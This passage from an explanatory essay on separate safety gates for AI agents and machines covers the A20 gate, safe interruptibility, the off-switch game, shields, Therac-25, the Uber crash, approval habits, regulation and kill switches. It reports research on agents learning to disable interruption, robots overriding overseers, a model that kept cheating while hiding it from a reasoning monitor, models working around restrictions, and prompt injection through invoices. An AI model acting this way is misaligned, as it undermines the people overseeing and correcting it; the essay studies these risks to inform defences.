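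Microsoft blamed the unpacking routine in its support articles, while the computer maker AST blamed the position of the gate. OS/2 Museum agrees with AST. Both companies were partly right, since the error occurred only when the routine was faulty and the gate was letting A20 through, but only the gate's position explains why the same files had worked for years.

DOS 5.0 recognized several versions of the old routine and corrected them in memory as each program loaded. Microsoft's *the original appcompat solving a 20 year old mystery for me* describes a programmer who found that the code in a debugger differed from the code on disk, because DOS had rewritten it without warning. Microsoft patented the technique and also used it on some old copy-protected programs and on a DOS extender that the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 used.

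But DOS made these corrections only when it had loaded itself into the high memory area. Otherwise it assumed that the gate was blocking. When that assumption was wrong, Microsoft's own EDIT program, supplied with DOS 5.0, could fail because it ran on a copy of QBASIC packed with the old routine. It would have been better for DOS to check the gate's actual position, as Linux does, before deciding whether to make the corrections.

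DOS 5.0 also had a LOADFIX command, which loaded a program above the first 64K. Loading programs there was one of the fixes IBM could have chosen in 1984 instead of the gate.

### Retiring the gate

By 2000, Intel and Microsoft were trying to retire the gate. *PC System* (2000), a chapter of their PC 2001 design guide, required manufacturers to keep the A20M# signal permanently inactive at the processor. Programs could still write to port 92h, but the guide required that this leave address bit 20 unchanged. The guide described what the companies wanted in a good Windows PC. Meeting its requirements was not a condition for running Windows, so manufacturers could ignore them. Intel and Microsoft's *Executive Summary* also told manufacturers that software supplied with a PC must not rely on MS-DOS. That made sense, because the gate was safer to remove once the programs that needed it were gone.

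In *Re: The latest instance in the A20 farce*, a message to Linux developers, Anvin (2001) complained that the guide removed the A20 function from bit 1 of port 92h without forbidding manufacturers to use the bit for something else, as some were known to do. A start-up program that set the bit as a precaution could therefore trigger an unrelated function. In the same discussion, Dunlap (2001) pointed out that the BIOS no longer had to offer the call that enables A20. Anvin wanted the guide to require the call and have it do nothing, which would have been easy and would have let old software keep getting a valid reply.

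Sources differ on when Intel removed the function from its processors. Some give 2008, while others give 2013 and the Haswell processors, citing a sentence in Intel's June 2013 manual which says that A20M# "may be absent" on newer 64-bit processors. That sentence was already in the November 2008 edition of the manual, though not in the February 2008 edition.

That dates the warning to 2008, but "may be absent" doesn't establish which processors lacked the function. RayeR (2009), in *New Xeon's no A20*, quotes a forum post about a German magazine's report that newer Xeon server processors no longer supported it. But a reader of OS/2 Museum found that switching A20 still more or less worked on Skylake, two generations after Haswell, though they suspected the computer's firmware was imitating it. The safest conclusion is that Intel stopped promising the function in 2008 and removed it unevenly.

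IBM's earliest source files that mention the gate are dated November 1983, so even that warning took 25 years to appear. Real mode, which made the gate necessary, has lasted longer. Intel later proposed a simplified design called X86S, which would have dropped 16-bit addressing, but abandoned it after hearing from the industry. Intel's processors still start in the same state as an 8086.

### Learning from interruptions

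Programmers adapted to the A20 gate by writing new versions of their software. A controller that learns by trial and error can adapt to a gate without anyone intending it, if being blocked changes its reward.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person switches the robot off and carries it back in. The robot may then learn to stay indoors, although its owners still want it to go out in dry weather.

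A controller is *safely interruptible* if, in the long run, it chooses its actions as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. It then has no learned reason to avoid interruptions or to seek them. Whether a controller has this property can depend on a small detail of how it learns.

Two common methods, *Q-learning* and *Sarsa*, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow if the controller takes action a in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate a little toward a target. Let r be the reward just received, s′ the new situation, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight:

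Q-learning target = r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′)

Sarsa target = r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually comes next

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for fetching boxes outside, 6 for sorting indoors, and 0 when a person stops it outside, which happens on half its trips. Going out brings no reward by itself, and the discount factor γ is 1.

- Q-learning values going out at 10, because fetching is the best action available outside. Since 10 is more than 6, the robot goes out.
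- Sarsa averages what happens next, which is fetching half the time and stopping half the time. It values going out at 5, so the robot stays indoors.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is not. They also fix Sarsa by calculating its target from the action the controller would have chosen, rather than the one an operator forced on it.

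An experiment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Jan Leike and colleagues, 2017) fits this result. A simulated agent had to cross a square where it had a 50% chance of being stopped, but it could first take a detour to a button that disabled the interruption. A2C, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, went straight for the goal.

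The proof has limits as a basis for a protective gate. It describes behavior after unlimited practice by a controller that can keep trying every action in every situation. To allow enough practice, the scheme sometimes ignores an interruption early in training, which would be unacceptable for a light beam guarding a robot arm. Developers also usually train language-model agents on the reward from whole runs of their own actions, which is closer to Sarsa than to Q-learning in this respect. If blocked runs earn less, training will favor whatever avoids a block, which could mean obeying the rule or finding a way around it.

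### The off-switch game

A controller that can reason about its overseer might leave an off switch alone because it expects the overseer's decision to be useful. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues analyzed this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). In the game, a robot is considering an action but is unsure whether the person it works for would want the action taken. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person either allow the action or switch the robot off.

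Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0:

acting at once = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

waiting for a perfect overseer = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot gains 4 by waiting, because the overseer stops the action exactly when it would be harmful. The robot therefore has no reason to disable the switch, even if its only goal is to produce value for the person.

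If the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, the robot loses some good actions and carries out some bad ones:

waiting = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

Waiting is better than acting only if 6 − 10e is more than 2, so e must be below 0.4.

That threshold depends on how confident the robot is. If the action is good with probability p, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e. Waiting is then better than acting only while:

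e < 1 − p

The robot will defer only if the overseer is wrong less often than the robot expects its own action to be bad. A robot that is 95% sure its action is good would override an overseer who makes mistakes 6% of the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a general form of this objection, called the *problem of fully updated deference*. Once a system has learned all it can from people, its remaining uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to wait for them.

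A robot may be wrongly confident that it is more accurate than its overseer, in which case overriding the overseer would not be reasonable. Ryan Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a programming error in the robot's description of what people might want can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey argues for systems whose shutdown depends on a weaker assumption, such as one small verified module working correctly, which is close to the argument for a separate gate.

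Other objections apply even without a programming error. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Andrew Garber, Rohan Subramani and colleagues model a system that has information that the overseer lacks. Even if the overseer is perfectly rational, the best strategy for both sides sometimes has the system act without asking. Letting them exchange a limited amount of information can make the system ask less often. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), Sven Neth adds that an AI system might not value new information in the way the game assumes, and might not expect to learn people's true preferences by waiting.

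These objections seem strong enough to rule out relying on deference alone. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic (2026) reported that in most of the cases it found, its models had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

The system doesn't decide whether to wait at a separately controlled gate, so the gate doesn't depend on the system's beliefs about its overseer. The arithmetic is still useful to the gate's owner. In the example, an owner whose reviewers decide wrongly more than 40% of the time would do better without the review.

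### Training behind a shield

A shield, which blocks or replaces unsafe moves, also affects learning if it is present during training. Suppose the cart from the previous section has five free cells ahead and a speed of 2. The controller proposes speeding up, but the shield makes the cart keep its speed, which leads to a reward of 8. The training program has to decide which action to credit with that reward.

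| How training scores a replaced action | Learned value of speeding up | If someone removes the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Credits only the action the cart carried out | Whatever value it started with | The cart may speed up and crash |
| Credits the proposed action with the result | 8 | The cart may speed up and crash |
| Gives the proposed action a penalty | Less than 8 | The cart will usually keep its speed |

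In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues discuss the second and third choices. They note that if unsafe proposals can earn ordinary rewards, the controller may learn to make them, so the shield has to stay in place after training. Similarly, the A20 gate hid the consequences of EXEPACK's fault, so nobody had a reason to correct it.

A penalty makes the controller less dependent on the shield, but if the check is a learned judge, the controller can learn to evade it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model on programming tasks while another model read its written reasoning and penalized any stated intention to cheat. With enough training, the first model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

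A penalty from a fixed rule carries less of this risk. If the payments gate compares the payee with a list, no wording of the request can change the result. The assistant could still learn to avoid the penalty by using another route to the money, so training should not start until the gate has complete mediation.

Whatever the training method, the developers should test the trained controller once in simulation without the shield. The number of crashes shows how much the controller has come to depend on the shield.

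### Why ungated records can mislead

Ray, who proved which rules a gate can enforce, also shows why a firm considering one can go wrong by counting the actions in last year's records that the gate would have blocked and assuming the rest would have happened anyway.

Suppose two invoice assistants both try to pay a fraudulent invoice. Without a gate, each pays it and finishes, so their records are identical. With a gate, the first stops after the block, while the second splits the invoice into two smaller payments and tries again. To prevent every fraudulent payment, the gate has to intervene once with the first assistant and at least twice with the second. Ray uses a similar pair of two-step systems to prove that no calculation based only on ungated records and a judge's scores can always determine which kind of system the firm has. The proof is simple because the two systems behave differently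 only after something blocks them.

Ray also ran an agent on the same 389 tasks with and without each of two learned judges as its gate:

| Judge used as the gate | Attacks that succeeded only without the gate | Attacks that succeeded only with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 3 billion parameters | 34 | 5 |
| Larger, 7 billion parameters | 29 | 22 |

The smaller judge clearly helped, but it blocked most of the agent's calls. The larger one prevented 29 attacks, but another 22 succeeded only when it was in place, and the net difference of seven could easily be chance. Ray takes the attacks in the last column as proof that blocking changes what the agent does next. If the agent's runs vary, some of those attacks would have appeared anyway, and a second set of runs without a gate would show how many.

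A gate can benefit from tracking how the agent reacts. Ray calculated the best possible gates for a small artificial model in which a blocked agent may try again. With at most 5% of runs allowed to be unsafe, a gate with one fixed threshold had a penalty of 1.137, mostly from interfering with harmless actions. The penalty fell to 0.863 for a gate that also used the step number, and to 0.551 for one that remembered everything so far. These results don't come from a real agent, but they suggest that a gate should record refused proposals as well as completed actions. After refusing a $2,300 payment, for instance, it could look more closely at two payments of $1,150 to the same supplier.

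Before relying on a gate, the firm should therefore run its assistant with the gate switched on, in a copy of its systems where no real money moves. It should repeat this test after changing the model, because a new model may react differently to the same refusal.

### Taking out the interlocks

Designers sometimes adapt to a gate by deciding they no longer need it. The best-known example is the Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer with radiation, whose history Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

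The Therac-25 could treat a patient directly with a weak electron beam, or aim a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. The strong beam was extremely dangerous without the target in place. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to keep the beam from firing in that state. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, relied on software for much of this protection and left out some of the hardware safeguards.

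Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died as a result. One fault meant that if an operator selected X-rays by mistake and changed the entry to electrons within about eight seconds, the machine could be set up partly for X-rays and partly for electrons.

Another fault was a kind of wraparound. The software used a one-byte number to signal whether to check the turntable, and any value except zero meant "check". The program added one to the number on each pass instead of setting it to one. A byte can't hold 256, so on every 256th pass the number returned to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong position.

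The Therac-20 had some of the same software faults. After the accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago found that students who typed unusual sequences of commands on a Therac-20 sometimes blew its fuses. The hardware protection had been stopping the dangerous settings, so a blown fuse was the only sign of the software fault. As with EXEPACK, a working gate had hidden the fault, so the older machine's good record was little evidence that its software was sound.

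The Therac-25's operators had also adapted to its malfunction messages. The machine often paused with a cryptic message such as "Malfunction 54", and one therapist reported around 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Most malfunctions had nothing to do with patient safety, and the operator could resume treatment by pressing one key. In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the machine gave a patient an overdose and then displayed a malfunction message. The operator pressed the key to resume, and the machine fired at the patient again.

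The manufacturer's eventual corrections included a hardware device that could shut off the beam independently of the software. A firm can avoid repeating the original mistake by checking whether a gate has refused anything before removing it. A payments gate that hasn't refused anything for a year may be unnecessary, but one that has refused 30 payments is still useful, even if no money was lost.

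### A car with its emergency brake switched off

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever its experimental driving computer was in control. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, one concern was that the two systems might interfere with each other.

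Uber's computer detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision but kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. It discarded her earlier path with each change, so it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car. It recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second at that point to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and it was not designed to brake at full force when full braking could no longer prevent a collision.

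That left the person in the driver's seat as the last protection. She had been watching a video on her phone and looked up too late. The board blamed both her inattention and Uber's failure to supervise its operators and guard against complacency. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own braking system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but the margin is large. After the crash, Uber changed its equipment so that Volvo's braking system could stay active under computer control, which shows the conflict between the two systems had a technical solution.

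Uber had a problem with false alarms, because a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash behind it. Uber solved that problem by switching off the independent brake and delaying the computer's response, which meant relying more on a person who had little to do for hours at a time. The Auto GCAS engineers described earlier faced similar complaints about false alarms in fighter aircraft, but they reduced the alarms by making the system act later and more forcefully.

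### Approving by habit

Coding agents now put many people in a similar position. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, can ask the user for permission before it edits a file or runs a command, which makes the user part of the gate. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of these requests.

That number alone doesn't show that users are careless. If 7% of the requests are bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 93%, but so could one who approves nearly everything without reading. In the off-switch example, if the overseer allows every action, waiting is worth 2 to the robot, the same as acting without asking, so the user would spend time on each request and gain nothing.

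Many users stop answering approval requests. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That can be a sensible way to supervise work on files they can restore, but stepping in afterwards is too late for a payment or a deleted database.

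Anthropic's auto mode replaces many approval requests with a learned classifier. In the company's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It is probably better than a user who approves everything, but not clearly better than one who reads each request.

Fixed limits can reduce requests without relying on a judge. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic describes confining Claude Code to certain folders and network addresses, so that it can work freely inside them and has to ask only to go outside. In the company's own use, this cut requests by 84%. The remaining requests would be the ones most worth reading.

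The firm with the invoice assistant can measure its manager's attention. Every week or two, it can add a test payment to the approval queue, addressed to another account the firm owns. The manager should refuse these payments. If the manager approves three out of ten, the firm can estimate how often a fraudulent invoice would get through. It can then send the manager fewer requests, or lower the amount that the assistant can pay after a single approval.

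## Who requires a separate gate, who doubts it, and why

The firm with the invoice assistant can decide whether to install a payments gate. The maker of a robot arm has less freedom, because European law regulates how machines stop and who may change their safety limits. But none of the main AI laws or guidance requires a gate that is non-learned, separately controlled and regularly tested. The US Market Access Rule, which dates from 2010 and covers only brokers, comes closer than any of them.

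### A stop button in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring and those built into regulated products like lifts and medical devices. The people overseeing such a system must be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar, according to *Article 14*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act.

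The article requires that a person be able to step in, but it doesn't require anything to block a harmful action automatically. Knight Capital's staff were at their desks throughout its trading disaster, so a stop button is much weaker protection than a gate. The provider may build the stop into the AI system or leave it to the customer, and the article sets no schedule for testing it. A stop command that the model could ignore would probably break the rule, because the system has to halt. The duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so companies can argue about how much it requires of them.

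One paragraph of the article comes close to requiring a gate. When a high-risk system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, the user may not act on the result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is an AND condition, but people do the checking instead of a fixed rule. However, national or EU law can waive it for police, border control, migration and asylum, which probably covers many of the most likely users.

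The article was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed it because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of an AI system before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling that system without complying until it significantly changes the design.

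### Machines that learn

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, is more specific. It covers control systems with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning roughly that the machine's behavior can change through learning. Several of its requirements match parts of a protective gate:

- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
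- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- Users must be able to test the safety functions where this applies, and the manufacturer has to supply any special equipment they need for it.
- A stop command takes priority over a start command, and releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine.

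A neural network that could raise its own speed limit near people would break these rules. The regulation in effect requires separate control, although it specifies only the result and leaves the design to the manufacturer. It makes testing possible but does not set how often tests must be done.

The regulation also allows a learned safety component. A summary by the European Parliament lists such components among six categories that an outside body must assess. Ordinary presence detectors and safety logic units are on a less strict list, and manufacturers can generally certify these themselves if they follow the official European standards. A company can therefore use a neural network to detect people near the robot arm, but it will face more scrutiny than a company that uses a light beam. That seems a sensible way to favor fixed gates without banning learned ones.

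In the July 2026 amendments, the EU also took machinery out of most of the AI Act. The European Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. Industry welcomed this. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from a technology trade association, estimates that a typical small manufacturer would save up to €600,000 in the first year. The consumer organization BEUC, quoted in IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, objected that the amendments remove critical AI systems from the rules. Little seems lost on stopping a machine, since the Machinery Regulation covers it in more detail than Article 14 of the AI Act. BEUC's objection is more serious for requirements found only in the AI Act, because nobody knows yet how much of them the Commission will carry over.

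### The shutdown duty that Montana dropped

In April 2025 Montana's governor signed a law on AI that controls critical infrastructure. The law does not require shutdowns, although Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still describes it as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure".

The original bill for Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would have required operators to be able to disable the AI's control of a facility and return it to people within a reasonable time. They would also have had to test, and review every year, a plan for running the facility without the AI. An amended draft shows that lawmakers removed both requirements. The version that the Montana Legislature passed requires operators only to write a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system. The policy must take account of a recognized framework, such as "ISO/IEC 4200",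 apparently a slip for the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001.

Even this duty may cover little, because it applies to AI that makes, or contributes substantially to, a "consequential decision", which the act doesn't define. In other US proposals on AI, the term usually means a decision about someone's job, loan or housing, so it's unclear whether opening a valve at a waterworks counts.

The act may also make a later shutdown rule harder to defend. Government restrictions on the use of computers must now be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down an AI-controlled facility as an example of such an interest. The final act replaced that example with writing a risk management policy. The list of examples is not exhaustive, so a state agency could still argue for a shutdown rule, but with less support from the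 text.

### Guidance for plants and factories

Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on December 3, 2025. This voluntary advice covers AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical processes such as power generation. The agencies warn that a model of an industrial process can become less accurate over time, and that adding AI can lead to a plant's safety procedures being bypassed. They advise against leaving safety decisions to language models. That favors a non-learned safety system, though the agencies don't prescribe one.

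*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, describes the arrangement more directly. It covers three ways of combining AI and safety functions. In one, a safety function without AI protects people from equipment that AI controls, so it is effectively a non-learned gate. Another puts the AI inside the safety function. Nemko Digital, a company that advises on AI compliance, points out that a technical report of this kind offers information and sets no requirements.

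A successor that sets requirements, TS 22440, is in preparation. In BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the scope of its guidance volume again includes conventional safety functions around a system that uses AI. The volume of examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on April 11, 2026. Companies will have to follow the finished specification only if a law, a customer or an insurer requires it.

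| Rule or guidance | Status | Must the gate be non-learned? | Separately controlled? | Regularly tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | No gate required, only a way for people to stop the system | No | No |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 20, 2027 | No, but learned safety components need outside assessment | Largely | Users must be able to test, with no set interval |
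| Montana's 2025 act | In force | No gate or stop required | No | No |
| Agencies' guidance on operational technology | Voluntary | Advises against language models for safety decisions | No | No set interval |
| TR 5469 | Voluntary | Describes this as one option | No | No |

### Guarantees that do not depend on the model's values

People who want stricter requirements point out that tests may not distinguish a model that will always respect a spending limit from one that respects it only when it detects a test. A fixed gate avoids this problem because its guarantee covers every possible output. The forty-line program compares the day's total with $2,000 whatever payment the assistant proposes, and for whatever reason.

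David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024), including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, generalized this idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model. Where certainty is impossible, the proof can establish a probability:

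probability that the specification holds, according to the world model ≥ 1 − ε

For the robot arm, the specification might be that the moving arm never touches a person. The world model would include how fast people walk and how well the brakes work, and ε might be one in a million per year of use. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so an AI system could write the proof without anyone having to trust the system.

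Proving this about a small gate and a fallback controller, as in the Simplex design, is usually far easier than proving it about the neural network itself. The network can then propose any action.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), the mathematician and software engineer Andrew Dickson doubted how far the method can go, because a proof is about a model, and people, living cells and whole societies are too complicated to model accurately enough. His objection is stronger for broader specifications. A payment cap needs a model of little more than the bank's interface, and the robot arm needs one of brakes and walking speeds, which engineers already have. A guarantee that the assistant never misleads a customer would need a model of what customers believe, which nobody knows how to write. So the approach is convincing for narrow rules but still speculative for a general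 assistant.

Bengio and colleagues (2025) have since proposed a partial way around this with *Scientist AI*, a learned system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. One use would be as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI's action will cause serious harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. With a threshold of one in a million and an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, the expected number of harmful actions would be at most 0.365 a year. But that holds only if the estimates are right, and they come from a trained model. The guardrail might be an unusually good judge, but it would have the same weakness as other learned judges.

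### A well-meaning model can still be deceived

Bhattarai and Vu argue that good values would not be enough even if developers could verify them. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. If an invoice contains a sentence written to look like an order from the manager, nothing in the text proves who wrote it, so an assistant that is only trying to help might obey it.

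They compare this with SQL injection, an attack from the 1990s in which someone types a database command into a form that expects a name. Programmers tried filtering out suspicious words, but attackers found other wordings. The lasting solution was to send the database the command and the data separately, so that it never treats data as a command. Defending against buffer overflows, an older attack on programs' memory, also required protection outside the program under attack.

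The danger is greatest when an agent reads text from untrusted sources, has access to private data, and can act on the outside world. The invoice assistant meets all three conditions. Removing any one would reduce the danger, but the assistant wouldn't be much use for paying invoices if it couldn't read suppliers' emails or make payments.

Bhattarai and Vu also state a theorem: if a system uses only the content of the text to distinguish commands from data, some text will make it confuse the two with a probability above zero. This is a valid warning against guarantees based on training alone, but the theorem doesn't establish how large the probability is. One in a trillion would satisfy it and be too small to matter in practice. Fixed gates can fail too, through bugs or worn-out relays. A better argument for them is that a person can find a bug in forty lines of code and remove it for good,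 which nobody can yet do with a large neural network.

Errors also accumulate when agents work in a chain. In an example from Bhattarai and Vu, each agent is right 94.3% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, a chain of ten agents succeeds about 56% of the time (0.943¹⁰). A spending limit at the end of the chain doesn't improve the agents' work, but its reliability doesn't fall as the chain grows.

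### Harm through words and information

General agents can do much of their harm without taking any action that a simple rule would forbid. Suppose a research group shares an assistant that remembers what it learns. It helps one scientist with an experiment and saves the method in the group's notes. Later another user asks what the group is working on, and the assistant reveals unpublished results just by reading those notes and answering the question.

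Bhattarai and Vu, who describe this case, propose labeling each piece of information with a level, such as untrusted, internal or confidential, and letting it move only to places with the same or a higher level. The gate compares two labels and doesn't have to process the text's meaning. If the system had labeled the experiment as confidential, the assistant could not have saved it in notes that everyone can read.

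Labels turn some questions of meaning into questions that fixed code can answer, but they also spread to any text that draws on labeled material. A ten-page summary that draws on one confidential sentence becomes confidential, and someone then has to approve its release, which brings back the problem of people approving out of habit. Labels also can't show whether a claim is true or advice is good.

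Fixed rules about wording are weaker still. An attacker can put a forbidden request inside a picture, which a filter that checks only typed text will miss. A gate on the resulting payment works the same way whether the instruction arrived as text, image or speech, so it makes sense to put fixed gates on actions and leave the content of messages to learned judges and people. An agent that mainly produces text therefore gets little protection from a fixed gate.

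### False confidence

Critics also worry that if companies rely on gates, they will become careless about other safeguards and spend less on *alignment*, the work of training models to have good aims.

A made-up example shows when the first worry matters. Suppose the firm's assistant proposes a fraudulent payment in one task in 1,000 and sends a seriously misleading email just as often. The firm adds a payments gate that misses one fraudulent payment in 100, then feels safe enough to switch to a cheaper assistant that makes both mistakes ten times as often.

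| | Fraudulent payments made | Misleading emails sent |
|---|---|---|
| Careful assistant, no gate | 1 in 1,000 tasks | 1 in 1,000 tasks |
| Careful assistant, with gate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cheaper assistant, with gate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

The firm's money is still safer than it was at the start, but its customers are worse off. False confidence mainly harms whatever the gate doesn't cover. A gate that is broken without anyone knowing is worse, because then the payments are unprotected too, as Anthropic found with its network block.

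Bhattarai and Vu reply to the second worry that alignment concerns what a model tries to do, while a gate concerns what it is permitted to do. They accept that both matter. This answers the worry in principle, but a company under pressure could well cut funding for whichever kind of safety work looks less urgent. There seems to be no good evidence on whether gates have reduced spending on alignment.

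The Machinery Regulation has a useful rule that an emergency stop must back up other protective measures and never replace them. It would also help if every gate came with a list of what it doesn't protect against. Wu and colleagues provide one, noting that their execution grants don't establish that the request matches what the person meant or that the supporting evidence is true. Their gate can confirm that a forged delivery note is present, current and in the right format, and then let the payment through.

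### Speed and usefulness

A fixed check is seldom too slow for language-model agents. Bhattarai and Vu aim for a median decision time under 50 milliseconds. That would be far too slow for fast stock trading, but brokers have specialized hardware that makes the required checks in millionths of a second.

The larger drawback is that the gate prevents some useful work. In the tests described earlier, human-written rules made a household robot slightly less successful at safe tasks, and CaMeL hurt the performance of groups of agents much more. Bhattarai and Vu rightly reply that every useful deployment restricts an agent somehow, and that writing the restrictions down is better than hoping the model infers them, but the agents still get less done.

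Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on the size of the harm the gate prevents. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks a month worth $5 each, and a gate stops it from completing 200 of them, at a cost of $1,000 a month. If the gate prevents a harm that would cost $50,000, it pays for itself when that harm would otherwise occur in more than 2% of months, or about once every four years. The same gate would be a waste of money for an agent that sorts holiday photographs that are all backed up.

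### Nvidia's case against kill switches

An override can become a target for attackers. Nvidia made this argument in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, an August 2025 post by its chief security officer, David Reber. Some US lawmakers wanted AI chips to verify their location, to prevent smuggling to China, and others in the debate had suggested ways to disable chips remotely. Days before the post, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in one of its chips.

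Reber argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and that single points of control are always a bad idea. His historical example was the Clipper chip, a 1993 US government design that encrypted phone calls but let the authorities obtain the key. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that its 16-bit checksum was too short. By trying about 65,000 values, a user could forge the data the authorities relied on and still use the encryption.

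Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to object, since a chip that Washington could switch off would be hard to sell in China and elsewhere. The security argument is still sound, but the Clipper chip supports only part of it. Blaze found a way for users to evade the chip's control, but not a way for outsiders to take it over. The grounded A20 pin on the Xbox is a closer match, because attackers used an override to get in.

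The argument's force against gates depends on who controls the switch and which position causes harm. The payments gate is dangerous when it lets payments through, while an attacker who forces it to block causes some late fees at one firm. Blocking is the greater danger in a chip that runs a hospital's computers, and a hidden switch in every chip of that type could let one attacker shut down hospitals, banks and power companies at once. Reber did not object to features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, where the owner chooses and controls the software. A gate that the firm installs, controls and can inspect is much more like the phone feature than the kill switch.

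A kill switch is also a crude tool, because it stops all computing on the chip, harmful or not. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, by James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and Dalrymple (2025), proposes a more selective design, in which a separate processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure would check whether the use of a chip complies with agreed rules. This is close to a separately controlled gate, but Reber's objection still applies to anyone who can change the rules. If one government or company could change them alone, there would again be a single point of control.

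### Four deployments compared

The arguments for and against a separate gate are much stronger for some systems than for others, depending mostly on whether someone can specify the harmful actions in advance and whether the system has a safe state.

| Deployment | Harm that a fixed rule can specify | Harm that it would miss | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robot | Too fast, too close, too much force | Picking the wrong part | Usually standing still with the brakes on |
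| Trading system | Orders or positions that are too large | A bad strategy within the limits | Partial, because existing positions can still lose money |
| Coding agent | Writing outside its folder, contacting unapproved sites | A security hole in code that looks normal | Good until the code is in use |
| Open-ended personal assistant | Spending over a cap, contacting strangers | Bad advice, a tactless message, a wrong guess about what the user wants | Often doing nothing, but deadlines still pass |

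The case for a separate gate is strongest for the industrial robot. Engineers can measure what they need to limit, and their decades of experience with light beams and brakes apply whether or not a neural network plans the movements. The robot is also the only one of the four for which the rules on AI and machinery require anything close to a gate.

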